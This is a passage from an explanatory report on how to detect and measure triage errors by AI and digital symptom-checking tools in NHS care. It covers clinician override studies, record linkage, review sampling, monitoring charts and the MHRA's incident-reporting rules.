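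As a safeguard, the researchers also hid the wrong predictions from about half of the clinicians and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left more conditions untreated than they did with no AI. The clinicians had already confirmed they understood that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. If triage staff react similarly, a tool that leaves the urgency blank when its prediction is uncertain could make them less cautious. The test conditions were also more favourable for the safeguard than real use would be, because the researchers knew the diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction.

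Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A good triage tool would build trust in the same way, since staff might see hundreds of correct results before a dangerous one.

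Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments. It compared the notes of specialists whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with notes from consultations without it, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If doctors accepted its rare errors and otherwise reached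 their usual conclusions, the two sets of notes would still look much the same.

The effect's size in a working triage service is therefore uncertain, but it is probably smaller than in the mammogram experiment, where nearly a third of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong.

### What clinicians changed at NHS 111

The best large record of triage overrides in England comes from NHS 111 calls. About half of the calls that handlers triage with NHS Pathways then go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, phones the patient back and triages the case again with different software. The clinician's decision can be compared with the first disposition, but the results can't be applied directly to an AI tool because they come from rule-based telephone triage without machine learning.

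Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, analysed 98,946 such calls from April 2019 to October 2020. Clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of them, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15% (figures are rounded). Of the 36,424 calls that the first stage had marked for care within an hour, clinicians lowered 92% and moved 17% all the way down to self-care or no urgency. Of the calls marked for care within 24 hours, they raised 9% to care within two hours.

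Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked these patients' calls to hospital records. Within 24 hours of the clinician's triage, 21% had gone to an emergency department, been inpatients, or both.

| | First triage (call handler) | Second triage (clinician) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls marked for care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
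| Of these, went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Of these, became inpatients | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of all emergency department patients marked for care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of all inpatients marked for care within six hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |

The clinicians' urgent list was much shorter than the call handlers' list, and patients on it were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital. But it also left out more of the patients who were admitted. Emergency department staff rated 3,003 of the patients as needing immediate or very urgent care. Call handlers had marked 53% of these for care within an hour, and clinicians had marked 23%.

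In about 1.5% of all calls, a clinician chose a triage level less urgent than care within six hours and the patient was admitted to hospital within a day. Sexton and colleagues call this "potential" under-triage because an illness can get worse after a reasonable decision. Nearly two-thirds of these patients left hospital within a day.

The figures for emergency department visits are somewhat biased in the clinicians' favour, because patients heard the clinician's advice last and some went to hospital because the clinician told them to. Hospital admission is a better test because hospital staff decide it, although a patient usually has to reach the hospital first.

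Across the middle 95% of clinicians, the odds of raising the urgency varied about fivefold, as did the odds of lowering it. The odds of potential under-triage leading to a hospital stay varied about sixteenfold, after adjustment for patients' age, symptoms and other factors. Comparing only how often clinicians changed the urgency would therefore have understated how much they differed on this patient outcome.

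Override rates also depend on who does the first triage. At the Mayo Clinic in the United States, nurses on a telephone line use conservative triage software and can ask an emergency doctor for a second opinion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* that doctors agreed with the software in 56% of 15,196 consultations, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%.

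Of the patients whose urgency the doctors lowered, 32% still went to an emergency department within 72 hours, and 92% of those were sent home. Of the patients whose urgency the doctors raised, 73% went, and 88.5% of those were sent home. Overall, about 2.5% of the lowered group and 8% of the raised group went to an emergency department and did not go straight home after treatment. This suggests that the doctors' changes were often in the right direction. But the 2.5% and 8% include people who left before their care was complete, and Fogelson and colleagues did not study deaths or missed diagnoses.

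### When nurses and models disagree

A direct test of overrides in an emergency department would record what the model suggested, whether the nurse followed it, and what the patient turned out to need. The main recent studies compare nurses with models but don't show how nurses respond to a model's advice.

Nurses at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York predicted which patients would need a hospital bed, and researchers compared their predictions with a machine-learning model's on 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that more than 500 nurses took part and that adding their predictions to the model's gave no significant gain.

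If the nurses had much useful information that the model lacked, combining their predictions with the model's should have given better results. However, predicting who will need a bed is different from triage, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared urgency ratings from nurses and two chatbots with a physician's ratings for 1,505 children. Nurses matched the physician in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. If the nurses had replaced every ChatGPT rating with their own, accuracy would have fallen by 23 percentage points. Doing the same with Grok would have raised it by 6 points. The nurses' ratings would have been identical in both cases, so whether the overrides helped or harmed on balance would have depended on the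 tool.

Counting disagreements can also exaggerate the danger. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, a Finnish study, found 53.7% agreement between a symptom checker and a nurse. The checker chose the less urgent level in 151 of 877 cases, according to the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. Researchers examined the 21 most critical cases individually and concluded that none had compromised the patient's safety.

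### Suggestions that staff never see

All these comparisons require somebody to look at the case. Under selective checking, staff see only some dispositions and cannot override the rest.

Suppose the tool with 60 errors in 1,000 suggestions sends 600 patients to a pharmacy or self-care without review, and 40 of the errors are among them. The other 400 suggestions, with 20 errors, go to reviewer B, who again catches 90% of errors. Ignoring any needless changes, B makes 18 overrides. The service could report an override rate of 4.5% of checked suggestions or 1.8% of all suggestions. Both rates look better than the earlier 7%, but 42 errors remain instead of six.

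The NHS 111 study has this gap because it covers only calls that reached a clinician. About 15% of all callers get self-care advice from the first triage and usually hear from nobody else, so a study of overrides would miss them. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of people given such advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of these people had urgent needs, and 37% later went into hospital.

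A few calls marked for self-care reached a clinician, who raised the urgency in 63% of them. That figure can't be applied to everyone who got self-care advice, because these callers had presumably gone to a clinician for a reason. The Mayo Clinic figures are limited in a similar way because nurses chose which calls to discuss with a doctor, so a doctor never heard about a wrong disposition that a nurse confidently accepted.

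Staff can also repair a wrong route without overriding anything. Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues interviewed ten employees of a Swedish digital primary care service for *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape* (2026). One complained that patients could no longer choose between a psychologist and a doctor, so people with mental illness often ended up with the doctor. Another described phoning patients whose booking form lacked the boxes needed for a video meeting. If a doctor refers the patient to a psychologist at the end of the meeting, the triage log may still show the original disposition as accepted. Gyberg and colleagues note that such repairs can hide serious flaws in a system.

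For the NHS App tool, the meaning of any override rate will depend on whether clinicians review every result.

### When overrides become training data

Some developers, including those of Patchs, use staff decisions to retrain their tools. But staff see the tool's suggestion when they make these decisions, so it may influence what they decide.

Suppose 100 patients like Alan, all with heart emergencies, send requests and the tool marks every one as routine. Nurses working alone would have recognised 80 of the emergencies, but with "routine" on the screen they recognise 50. The developers then treat the nurses' decisions as the correct answers for the next version, so 50 emergencies enter the training data as routine cases instead of 20. The next version is likely to rate patients like Alan as less urgent than if it had been trained on decisions nurses made alone.

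When staff accept a tool's errors, its test results also look better. Suppose a tool misses all 100 emergencies in a group of patients and staff override it in 50 of them. A developer who treats staff decisions as correct will count only 50 misses. The more staff defer to the tool, the more accurate it will appear and the lower its override rate will be.

The loop doesn't always make a tool worse. If the earlier training data contained no patients like Alan, even 50 correct examples could improve it. No one appears to have published a measurement of how strong the loop is in a working triage tool.

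Training a tool on decisions by staff who haven't seen its suggestions would keep those suggestions from influencing its training data, but these decisions are imperfect too. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites error rates of 14.5% to 33% in emergency department triage. Sexton and colleagues found that the odds of an NHS 111 clinician choosing an urgent outcome differed 55-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. A model trained on decisions by a few cautious nurses would make different recommendations from one trained on decisions by their less cautious colleagues.

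Developers can reduce the problem by recording whether staff saw a suggestion before each decision and giving more weight to decisions made without one. The University of Manchester's background tests of new Patchs models will produce some independent decisions. Hospital diagnoses would be even better for emergencies, but they arrive late and exist only for patients who go to hospital.

### Better measures

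The easiest way to make override rates more informative is to split them by direction. At NHS 111, clinicians changed 85% of first-stage results, but that figure alone is weak evidence about safety. The 12% that they raised are more useful. Calls about chest pain had 2.7 times the odds of an increase compared with calls about abdominal pain, and calls about breathlessness had 1.6 times the odds. The triage questions for chest pain and breathlessness are therefore the first to examine for under-triage. Calls about earache and dizziness had the highest odds of a reduction, so the questions for those symptoms are good candidates for an over-triage review.

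Calculating each reviewer's override rate can reveal someone who accepts every suggestion, but rates based on few cases are imprecise. If a nurse overrides seven of 100 suggestions, her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A fair comparison also requires similar cases, since a nurse who works at night may see sicker patients.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest, as an example threshold, reviewing a model when its sensitivity differs by more than 5% between patient groups. Override rates can't replace sensitivity in this check, because if both the tool and the staff tend to miss heart attacks in women, staff will rarely override the tool for women, and the low rate will look reassuring. A high rate in one group can also have several explanations. In the Mayo Clinic study, patients who went to an emergency department after a doctor had raised their urgency were less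 likely to speak English than those whose doctor had agreed with the software. The software may have underestimated illness in patients who didn't speak English, or doctors may have been more careful when they had trouble understanding a patient.

**Blind second review** can find errors that both the tool and the first reviewer missed. A second clinician sees the patient's words and answers but not the tool's disposition or the first reviewer's decision. Reviewers A and B each accepted 930 suggestions, including 30 errors for A and six for B. In a random 500 from each, a reliable second reviewer would find about 16 of A's errors and three of B's. A sample of 50 from each would probably contain one or two of A's errors and none of B's, too few to tell the reviewers apart. Clinicians often disagree about urgency, so a third person should look at disputed cases before anyone counts them as errors.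 If staff check only some cases, the sample also has to include cases that none of them has seen.

A service can get an answer sooner with seeded cases, which are invented requests with a known correct disposition. If it gives each reviewer 20 seeded cases with wrong suggestions, reviewer A should catch about ten and reviewer B about 18. It also needs seeded cases with correct suggestions, because otherwise a reviewer who changed every suggestion would get a perfect score. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because results with an accurate tool don't show how staff will cope when it fails. Staff should know that the service uses test cases, and the software must stop an invented patient from taking a real appointment or ambulance.

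The most direct way to measure a tool's influence is to ask staff for a decision before they see its suggestion and again afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The switches increased agreement with the AI but reduced the number of correct answers by nine.

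The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate at which pathologists gave up a correct answer after wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

A service could hide the AI tool's suggestion for a random one in 50 requests until the nurse has entered her own urgency level, then ask for her decision again once she has seen it. Doing this for every request would take too long in a busy practice, and a nurse may be less willing than usual to change an answer she has already entered. A practice with about 770 online requests a month would collect roughly 185 pairs of decisions a year, although only about 12 would involve urgent or emergency requests.

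## How a wrong route is found in the data

Suppose nobody overrides the tool in Alan's case. It advises him to take an antacid, he closes the app, and the log shows a routine request that ended in self-care. He might feel better for a while, phone his practice on Monday, call an ambulance that night or die at home. The log is the same in all four cases. The people who run the tool will learn which happened only if somebody looks for Alan in another service's records.

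Nguyen and colleagues list eight ways to detect triage errors, including second reviews of cases, autopsies, surveys, malpractice claims and voluntary reports. Studies that used different methods found significantly different error rates. In 2022 there were no data on what happened to patients after a symptom checker made a mistake. The most detailed follow-up figures come from NHS 111's telephone service, because researchers have linked its calls to hospital and death records.

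### What patients do next

In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (2022), Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues linked London's NHS 111 calls from 2013 to 2017 with records from other urgent services. The table shows which service patients used next for the same problem when they had been advised to look after themselves.

| Next contact | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 213,148 | 83% |
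| Out-of-hours GP | 18,077 | 7% |
| Emergency department | 12,477 | 5% |
| NHS 111 again | 10,121 | 4% |
| Urgent care centre, walk-in centre or minor injuries unit | 3,853 | 1% |
| 999 | 273 | 0.1% |

Nakubulwa and colleagues count the 83% as having followed the advice, but that doesn't mean the advice was right. The linked records left out daytime GP appointments, so some of these patients may have seen their own GP, and others may have stayed at home when they needed care. The advice was missing from two-thirds of all the records.

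A second contact is usually the quickest sign of a wrong route to find, because the tool's log or the practice's phone records may already include it. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire between March and June 2020. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. Among these 1,200, the odds of having received non-urgent advice on the first call were 1.8 times as high for people who contacted the service twice as for those who rang once, and four times as high for those with three or more contacts. But 88% of the 1,200 rang only once, so an alert for repeat callers would have missed most of them.

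A 999 call after self-care advice is much rarer and points more strongly to a problem. In London, a 999 call was the next contact in about 1 in 945 cases. This figure leaves out patients who phoned 111 again and got an ambulance that way, and patients whose families drove them to hospital.

Emergency department visits reveal more wrong routes. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to visits within 48 hours. Of the callers told to look after themselves or seek primary care, 10.5% went to an emergency department, and 3.8% were then admitted to hospital. Hospital data miss most misrouting of minor problems. A patient with a dental abscess who is wrongly sent to a GP loses time and stays in pain, but may never go to a hospital.

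A pharmacist who sends a patient back to the GP can reveal this kind of mistake within a day. If the tool had sent Alan to a pharmacy and the pharmacist had asked about the stairs, the referral back would have been the first sign that the route was wrong. That sign is usable only if the pharmacist records the referral and the practice connects it to the original request. If the pharmacist just tells Alan to ring his doctor, or sells him an antacid, the mistake won't appear in the data. Some referrals back are a normal part of care, because a pharmacist can do things the tool can't, such as look at a rash or take a blood pressure.

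For cancer, reviewers start from the diagnosis and look back through the patient's requests over the previous year or more. Sending a patient with a cough to a routine service once may have been reasonable, since few coughs are cancer. Three requests about the same cough, each sent to a pharmacy, would be a better reason to examine the tool. Reviewers also have to include patients who never had a delay, because in hindsight almost any early symptom looks like a missed clue.

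Death is the clearest outcome in the data, but it is one of the hardest to attribute to a triage decision. In the COVID-19 study, 310 of the 24,335 people who got self-care or non-urgent advice died or needed organ support. Some of them may have been only mildly ill when they rang. The researchers could still use the linked records to find where triage could improve. Diabetes, which Alan also has, appeared to count for too little in triage decisions, and the researchers told the service about the risk among repeat callers.

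### How long to keep looking

A follow-up window has to be long enough for harm to appear, but short enough that a later event probably has the same cause. Sexton and colleagues chose 24 hours to make a shared cause more likely.

In Lewis and colleagues' data, 87% of the callers who went to an emergency department after self-care advice arrived within four hours, and half arrived within about an hour. Many of them can hardly have tried the advice. They had probably disagreed with it from the start, rather than getting worse at home.

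Serious deterioration can take much longer. A window of 72 hours from the first call would have included only 27% of the deaths and cases of organ support in the COVID-19 study, and a seven-day window 56%. Timing varies by illness, so a service that wants to find both missed heart attacks and missed cancers needs more than one window.

Two other studies give further rates. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) followed callers in Bradford for 72 hours. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* followed people in Yorkshire who rang the ambulance service with suspected COVID-19.

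| Study | Patients | Window | What followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Callers in the self-care category | 48 hours | Emergency department visit | 18.2% |
| Lewis and colleagues | Callers told to seek primary or community care | 48 hours | Emergency department visit | 8.5% |
| Pilbery and colleagues | All triaged callers, whatever the advice | 72 hours | Emergency department visit | 21% |
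| Marincowitz and colleagues | Suspected COVID-19, self-care or non-urgent advice | 30 days | Death or organ support | 1.3% |
| *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* | Suspected COVID-19, no emergency response | 30 days | Death or organ support | 3.5% |

The rows are hard to compare. The 21% in Bradford includes people whom NHS 111 told to go to hospital. The 18.2% in Yorkshire is more than three times the London figure for self-care. Part of the gap arises because Lewis and colleagues counted abandoned calls as self-care and included any visit within 48 hours, while the London study counted only the next contact. A service that changed its definitions from one year to the next could report a difference this large without any change in its triage.

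None of these figures is for an AI tool. Pilbery and colleagues couldn't follow users of NHS 111 Online, because their linked database has no patient-level data on them.

### An emergency visit is not proof of an error

Alan's neighbour, who does have indigestion, might get the same self-care advice, worry overnight and go to hospital for tests, even though the advice was correct. Another patient might get worse after a reasonable decision and go to hospital by following the instructions in the tool's message for that situation, in which case the triage worked. A GP may also have sent the patient to hospital, or the patient may have gone there with an unrelated injury.

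A lack of GP appointments is another possible cause. Among callers told to contact primary care within an hour, 15.1% went to an emergency department, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within 24 hours. Lewis and colleagues suggest that there may not be enough appointments at short notice, but note that the one-hour group was probably sicker. Changing the triage engine would not fix a shortage of appointments.

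The study by Lewis and colleagues is also the source of Sexton and colleagues' figure that 88% of emergency department visits after self-care advice were urgent. The figure also covers visits after primary care advice, and it is weaker than it sounds because the researchers counted a visit as urgent if the patient received any investigation, treatment or referral that required a full emergency department. Alan's neighbour could count as urgent because of his tests. *Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, which describes the database behind the study, takes an "urgent" visit to mean that the original advice was insufficient. That goes too far for a single patient, although a rising share of such visits would be a good reason to investigate.

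Admission rates can also mislead when they cover only people who went to an emergency department. Of all the callers NHS 111 told to attend one, 10.9% were admitted to hospital, compared with 3.8% of all those given low-urgency advice, so triage had put the two groups in the right order. Among only those who went, the order was reversed, with 15.8% of those told to go admitted, compared with 36.7% of those given low-urgency advice. The low-urgency callers who went had chosen to go against advice or had been sent on by a GP, so this group probably included the sickest of the low-urgency callers.

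These signals are therefore best for choosing which cases a clinician should read.

### Joining the records

The simplest way to link records in England is by NHS number and date of birth. Lewis and colleagues used that pair first. When one was missing, they tried the hospital's own patient number with the date of birth, then the name, sex, date of birth and postcode, and finally the sex, date of birth and postcode. The last combination finds more matches but can link the records of different people, such as twin brothers who live together.

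When record linkage misses a hospital visit, triage looks safer than it is. If 5% of patients go to hospital after self-care advice and the linkage misses a fifth of those visits, the measured rate is 4%. The patients it misses may also differ from the rest. Analysts in Yorkshire identified about 80% of callers who hung up before triage by finding other calls the same people had made to NHS 111. This method is most likely to miss people who rarely call.

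Patients log in to the NHS App, so a request made there should be easier to link to other records than an anonymous one. A consumer chatbot doesn't have the patient's NHS number, so it can't supply it for linking.

Researchers also need permission. Lewis and colleagues' database has approval from an NHS ethics committee and the Health Research Authority to hold records without each patient's consent. For the COVID-19 study, the ambulance service sent patients' identifiers to NHS Digital, which traced the patients and added hospital, GP and death records. The ambulance service and NHS Digital both removed patients who had opted out of sharing their data. The researchers then worked with codes instead of names. These steps protect patients, but once the link between code and person is gone, as in Brown and colleagues' Patchs trial, no reviewer can go back to the original request.

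The COVID-19 study was published 21 months after its last call, the Bradford study nearly three years after, and the Yorkshire study about four. The linkage itself was faster, since those gaps include analysis and peer review, but a one-off research project is still too slow to detect a problem with last month's software update. A service needs a standing link that brings in hospital data every week or month. Shaw and colleagues name data linkage among the challenges for AI triage in the NHS.

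### How many clean cases are enough

Outcome signals don't reveal every error, so clinicians also have to read a random sample of cases. If they read 100 cases that the tool sent to self-care and find no under-triage, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

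(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, p, is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 cases without an error. At five minutes a case, that would take a clinician 250 hours. A practice with 770 online requests a month would have to review every request for about four months.

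If reviewers find one error in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. They would need to review roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back below 1 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, they need 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000. The rule assumes a random sample too, and 3,000 requests from one month at one large practice are weak evidence about a different population or a later version of the software.

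A good tool can easily fail this test. The hypothetical tool that missed five emergencies among 8,915 patients sent elsewhere has a miss rate of about 1 in 1,800, well within the limit, but it would have only about a one in five chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A fair test needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few errors.

### Reviewing more of the low-urgency results

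Reviewers who check a simple random sample of sessions spend most of their time on the most common results. In April 2024, people completed 661,987 sessions on NHS 111 Online, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, and only 8% ended in self-care. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would include about 234 of those. Even if reviewers found all 234 to be correct, the true under-triage rate for self-care could be as high as 1.3%.

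Under-triage to self-care is also the error that other people are least likely to catch, because no staff are expecting the patient. It therefore makes sense to review a larger share of self-care cases than of other cases. The table uses the real number of sessions, but the review results are invented.

| Result | Sessions | Cases reviewed | Under-triage found | Sessions each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
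| Self-care | 51,683 | 1,500 | 15 (1%) | 34 |
| Primary care, dental care, prescription or other service | 472,184 | 1,200 | 6 (0.5%) | 393 |
| Ambulance or emergency treatment | 138,120 | 300 | 0 | 460 |

The reviewers found 21 errors in 3,000 cases, or 0.7%. That is too high an estimate for the whole service, because half the sample came from the group with the most errors. To correct for this, reviewers multiply each group's error rate by its number of sessions. This gives about 517 errors in the self-care group and 2,361 in the middle group, a total of 2,878, or 0.43% of all sessions.

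The estimate for self-care is now fairly precise, at roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. The overall estimate is less precise because about four-fifths of it comes from the six errors in the middle group, where the reviewers might by chance have found three or ten. Before it divides up the sample, a service has to decide whether it mainly wants to estimate the error rate for self-care or for its triage as a whole.

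The same weighting lets reviewers use the outcome signals without relying on them alone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients sent to self-care go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Clinicians read all 500 cases and find 50 errors. They also read 500 of the other 9,500 cases and find two errors. Each of these sampled cases represents 19 patients, so the two errors count as 38, and the estimated total is 88. Had the clinicians read only the cases with an emergency visit, they would have missed more than 40% of the estimated errors.

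### Spotting a change after an update

On 2 June 2020, NHS 111 in Yorkshire began using COVID-19 questions that included loss of taste or smell. Marincowitz and colleagues measured accuracy separately before and after the change. But only about 4,100 of the callers they studied phoned after it, and around 100 of those died or received organ support, so only a large change in sensitivity would have been detectable. The epidemic was also changing at the same time.

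A control chart tracks a more common event week by week. Suppose a tool sends 2,000 patients a week to self-care and 5% of them, or 100, normally go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Chance alone makes the count vary, with a standard deviation of about 10. The usual chart raises an alarm if a week's count is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 71 or above 129.

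Such a chart catches sudden failures well but is slow to detect small ones. If an update raised the rate from 5% to 5.5%, or 110 visits a week, the chart would take about eight months on average to signal the change.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each week, the service takes the previous total, adds the new count and subtracts 105, which is halfway between the normal 100 and the 110 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 50. The table shows invented data for ten weeks after an update.

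| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 108 | 112 | 103 | 117 | 109 | 106 | 121 | 104 | 113 | 114 |
| CUSUM | 3 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 41 | 40 | 48 | 57 |

No single week comes near 129, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10. If nothing else changed, these settings would produce a false alarm less than once in ten years on average. By week 10, there have been about 107 more emergency visits than normal. If the hospital data arrive six weeks late, the service finds out in week 16.

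A wave of flu or the closure of a walk-in centre would also push the total up. The best safeguard is to release the update to some practices first and run the same chart for the others. If both totals rise, the update is probably not the cause. The service should also check for a fall in visits, which could mean that the new version sends too many people to emergency departments to begin with.

### Testing a new version on live requests and old incidents

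A monitoring chart signals a problem only after patients have received the wrong advice. Running a new model in the background can reveal some of its faults earlier. The model receives the same live requests as the current system, and the software stores its results without showing them to patients or staff.

Reviewers can compare two models by reading only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose both models mark 10,000 requests as urgent or not urgent and agree on 9,600. They make the same errors on those, so only the other 400 need review. Say the new model lowers 150 of these to not urgent and raises 250 to urgent, and clinicians decide that 12 of the 150 and 30 of the 250 really were urgent. Overall, the new model would miss 18 fewer urgent cases and raise 82 more false alarms. It would also miss 12 urgent cases that the current model catches, and someone should review those individually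 before release, in case they have something in common.

The University of Manchester's planned background tests of new Patchs models will also check whether the models work equally well for different groups of patients. But the tests compare the models' decisions with those of staff, so if a model makes the same mistake as staff, it will count as a success.

Background running is also limited because the new model receives only the answers patients gave to the current system's questions. If the new model would have asked Alan about tightness on the stairs, it has no answer to use. Background running also can't show whether patients would follow the new advice.

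Replaying old incidents takes fewer resources, and a supplier can do it after every update. The supplier runs the original requests from past errors through the new version and checks that each now gets a safe disposition. Ilicki and colleagues did something similar with Swedish incident reports, but they had to reconstruct the cases from written descriptions. A service that has kept the patient's own words and answers can replay the real request, but only up to the first question in the new version that the patient never answered.

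One run per case is enough to test a rule engine, but a language model may need many. If the model gets Alan's case wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about a third of the time. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 60 runs without an error to show that the model gets that case wrong less than 5% of the time.

A supplier can tune a model until it passes every case in a test set of past incidents without making it any safer for new patients, so some of the incidents should stay hidden from the developers. The set also needs ordinary cases that belong in self-care, including men with real indigestion, because otherwise a version that sends everyone to hospital would pass.

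## How incidents are reported and investigated

Suppose Alan, the invented patient with heart trouble, takes the antacid the tool recommended and two days later has a heart attack, which he survives. His GP reads the hospital's letter, looks up his original request and suspects the tool misrouted him. She can report this in several places, but a report to one may not reach the others.

| Where the case can go | Who starts it | What they provide | Deadline | What can follow |
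|---|---|---|---|---|
| The practice's significant-event review | Any member of staff | What happened, why, and what could change | No fixed one | New working rules or training at that practice |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), NHS England's national record | Health service staff | An account of the event, what was involved and the degree of harm | No fixed one | A search for national patterns, sometimes a safety alert |
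| The tool's supplier | Practice, hospital or patient | The request, the result and the suspected fault | Depends on the contract | A correction, and possibly a report to the MHRA |
| Yellow Card, the MHRA's public reporting scheme | Anyone | The product, its maker, the problem and any injury | None | Questions to the manufacturer, a safety notice or limits on the product |
| Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) | Anyone with a concern | Evidence of a risk to patients | None | A national investigation, if HSSIB chooses the subject |
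| Coroner | Usually a doctor or the police, after a death | The circumstances of the death | For doctors, as soon as reasonably practicable | An inquest, and a report whose recipients have 56 days to reply |

The practice can start its own review within days, and it already has the request, the appointment book and the phone records. But some practices investigate badly. Mark Foster, aged 53, died of a blood clot in the lung in February 2024, the day after a GP at his practice had decided not to refer him to hospital. Twenty months later, the coroner found that the practice had still not completed its investigation and had no robust method of investigating incidents (Gomersal, 2025, *Mark Foster*). The case involved neither AI nor a triage tool.

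LFPSE collects incident reports from across the health service so that NHS England can look for patterns. NHS England's staff don't investigate each report, so they probably won't ask Alan's GP for the questionnaire. The supplier is in the best position to find a software fault, but it has an interest in finding the cause elsewhere. Some suppliers have their own channel for reporting incidents. A 2023 safety case for a GP hub using eConsult, an online consultation tool, lists a clinical incident reporting form among its documents.

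Health professionals in England and Wales report problems with medical software through Yellow Card, according to RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate systems. A GP who wants to report a problem with a triage tool may not know whether it counts as a medical device or who its legal manufacturer is.

### The manufacturer's deadlines

If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer has to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Since 16 June 2025, regulations for Great Britain have set these limits, counted from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident:

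- two days for a serious threat to public health
- ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health
- 15 days for any other serious incident, down from 30 under the earlier guidance

These are maximum time limits, and the manufacturer should report sooner if it has already established a likely link with the device. The rules apply to devices placed on the market or put into service from 16 June 2025, according to MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the post-market surveillance statutory instrument* (2025). That date is easy to apply to a new pacemaker, but harder to apply to software that a practice installed in 2023 and the supplier has kept updating.

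Manufacturers may have to report harm involving a triage tool even though the tool never touches the patient. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* covers indirect harm, which arises when someone acts, or fails to act, on the software's output. The AI Standards Hub's summary of the guidance lists delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment and absence of treatment as examples. Alan's case could involve all three.

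The weak point is that the supplier's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day it learns of the incident. Suppose the tool advises Alan on 1 March, he has his heart attack on 3 March, and his GP sees the hospital's letter on 17 March and tells the supplier on 24 March. The supplier then has until 3 April to report, more than a month after the advice. If the GP records the event only in LFPSE, the supplier may not learn of it until much later, and it will still not have missed a deadline.

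Manufacturers must also report trends and field safety corrective actions, as MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* explains. A corrective action is a step to reduce the risk from devices already in use, such as correcting a rule or switching off a function. A trend might be a rise in misroutings that are each too minor to report alone. The supplier can detect such a trend only if practices tell it about minor cases or it receives data on what happened to patients afterwards.

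### HSSIB's investigation of online consultation tools

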